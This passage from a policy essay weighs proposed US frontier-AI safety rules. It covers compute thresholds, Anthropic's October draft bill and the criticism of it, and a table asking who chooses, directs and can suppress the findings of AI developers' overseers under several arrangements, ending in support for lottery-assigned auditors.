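The fixed-cost argument depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. The plan is for frontier models, so a small custom model would normally fall outside it, but a badly chosen threshold could include it. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks objected in October that an earlier bill drafted by Anthropic treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Ball similarly argues that today's frontier threshold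 will eventually cover smaller firms, and favors regulating companies instead of models. Exempting companies below a certain revenue and funding audits through a proportional levy would answer most of the fixed-cost objection.

The October draft is better evidence that Anthropic sought favourable rules, but in the opposite direction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but those evaluators would still have hoped to be hired again.

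*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic then promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The November principles are stricter, but strict rules are easier to propose in an essay than in a bill. Neither proposal is an example of capture, because neither has become law. If Congress passes a version of one, it will be useful to compare the final text, clause by clause, with what Anthropic asked for.

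### What each arrangement leaves to the developer

It is easier to check which decisions a proposal would leave to the developer than to establish a company's motives. A rule can also be good even if its sponsor profits from it.

| Arrangement | Who picks the overseer? | Who decides what it sees? | Who can hold back its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's embedded pilots | Developer | Developer, by agreement | Developer, through redactions |
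| Government testers with legal access | Government | The law | Government |
| Assigned auditors | A lottery | The law | The public body that runs the scheme |
| Ball's private regulators | Developer, which may also decline them all | The private regulator's rules | Depends on the terms of the licence |
| Compulsory embedded evaluators with a right to publish | Depends on the statute | The law | A judge or independent official |
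| Liability alone | Nobody, until someone sues | A court | Often the two sides, through a confidential settlement |

By this test, Amodei's plan would leave developers with less discretion than they have now, which counts against calling it capture. If developers could still choose their evaluators or redact the reports, they would have more discretion than under a lottery. Ball's plan lets the company choose its regulator, which is the most important choice.

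Taking a decision away from a developer usually means giving it to an official, who may also be open to influence. Ball's worry about central regulators is therefore a good reason to use a lottery, which leaves the choice to neither. A lottery would also work with private regulators. The government could license several, let them compete to develop better methods, and assign developers to them at random.
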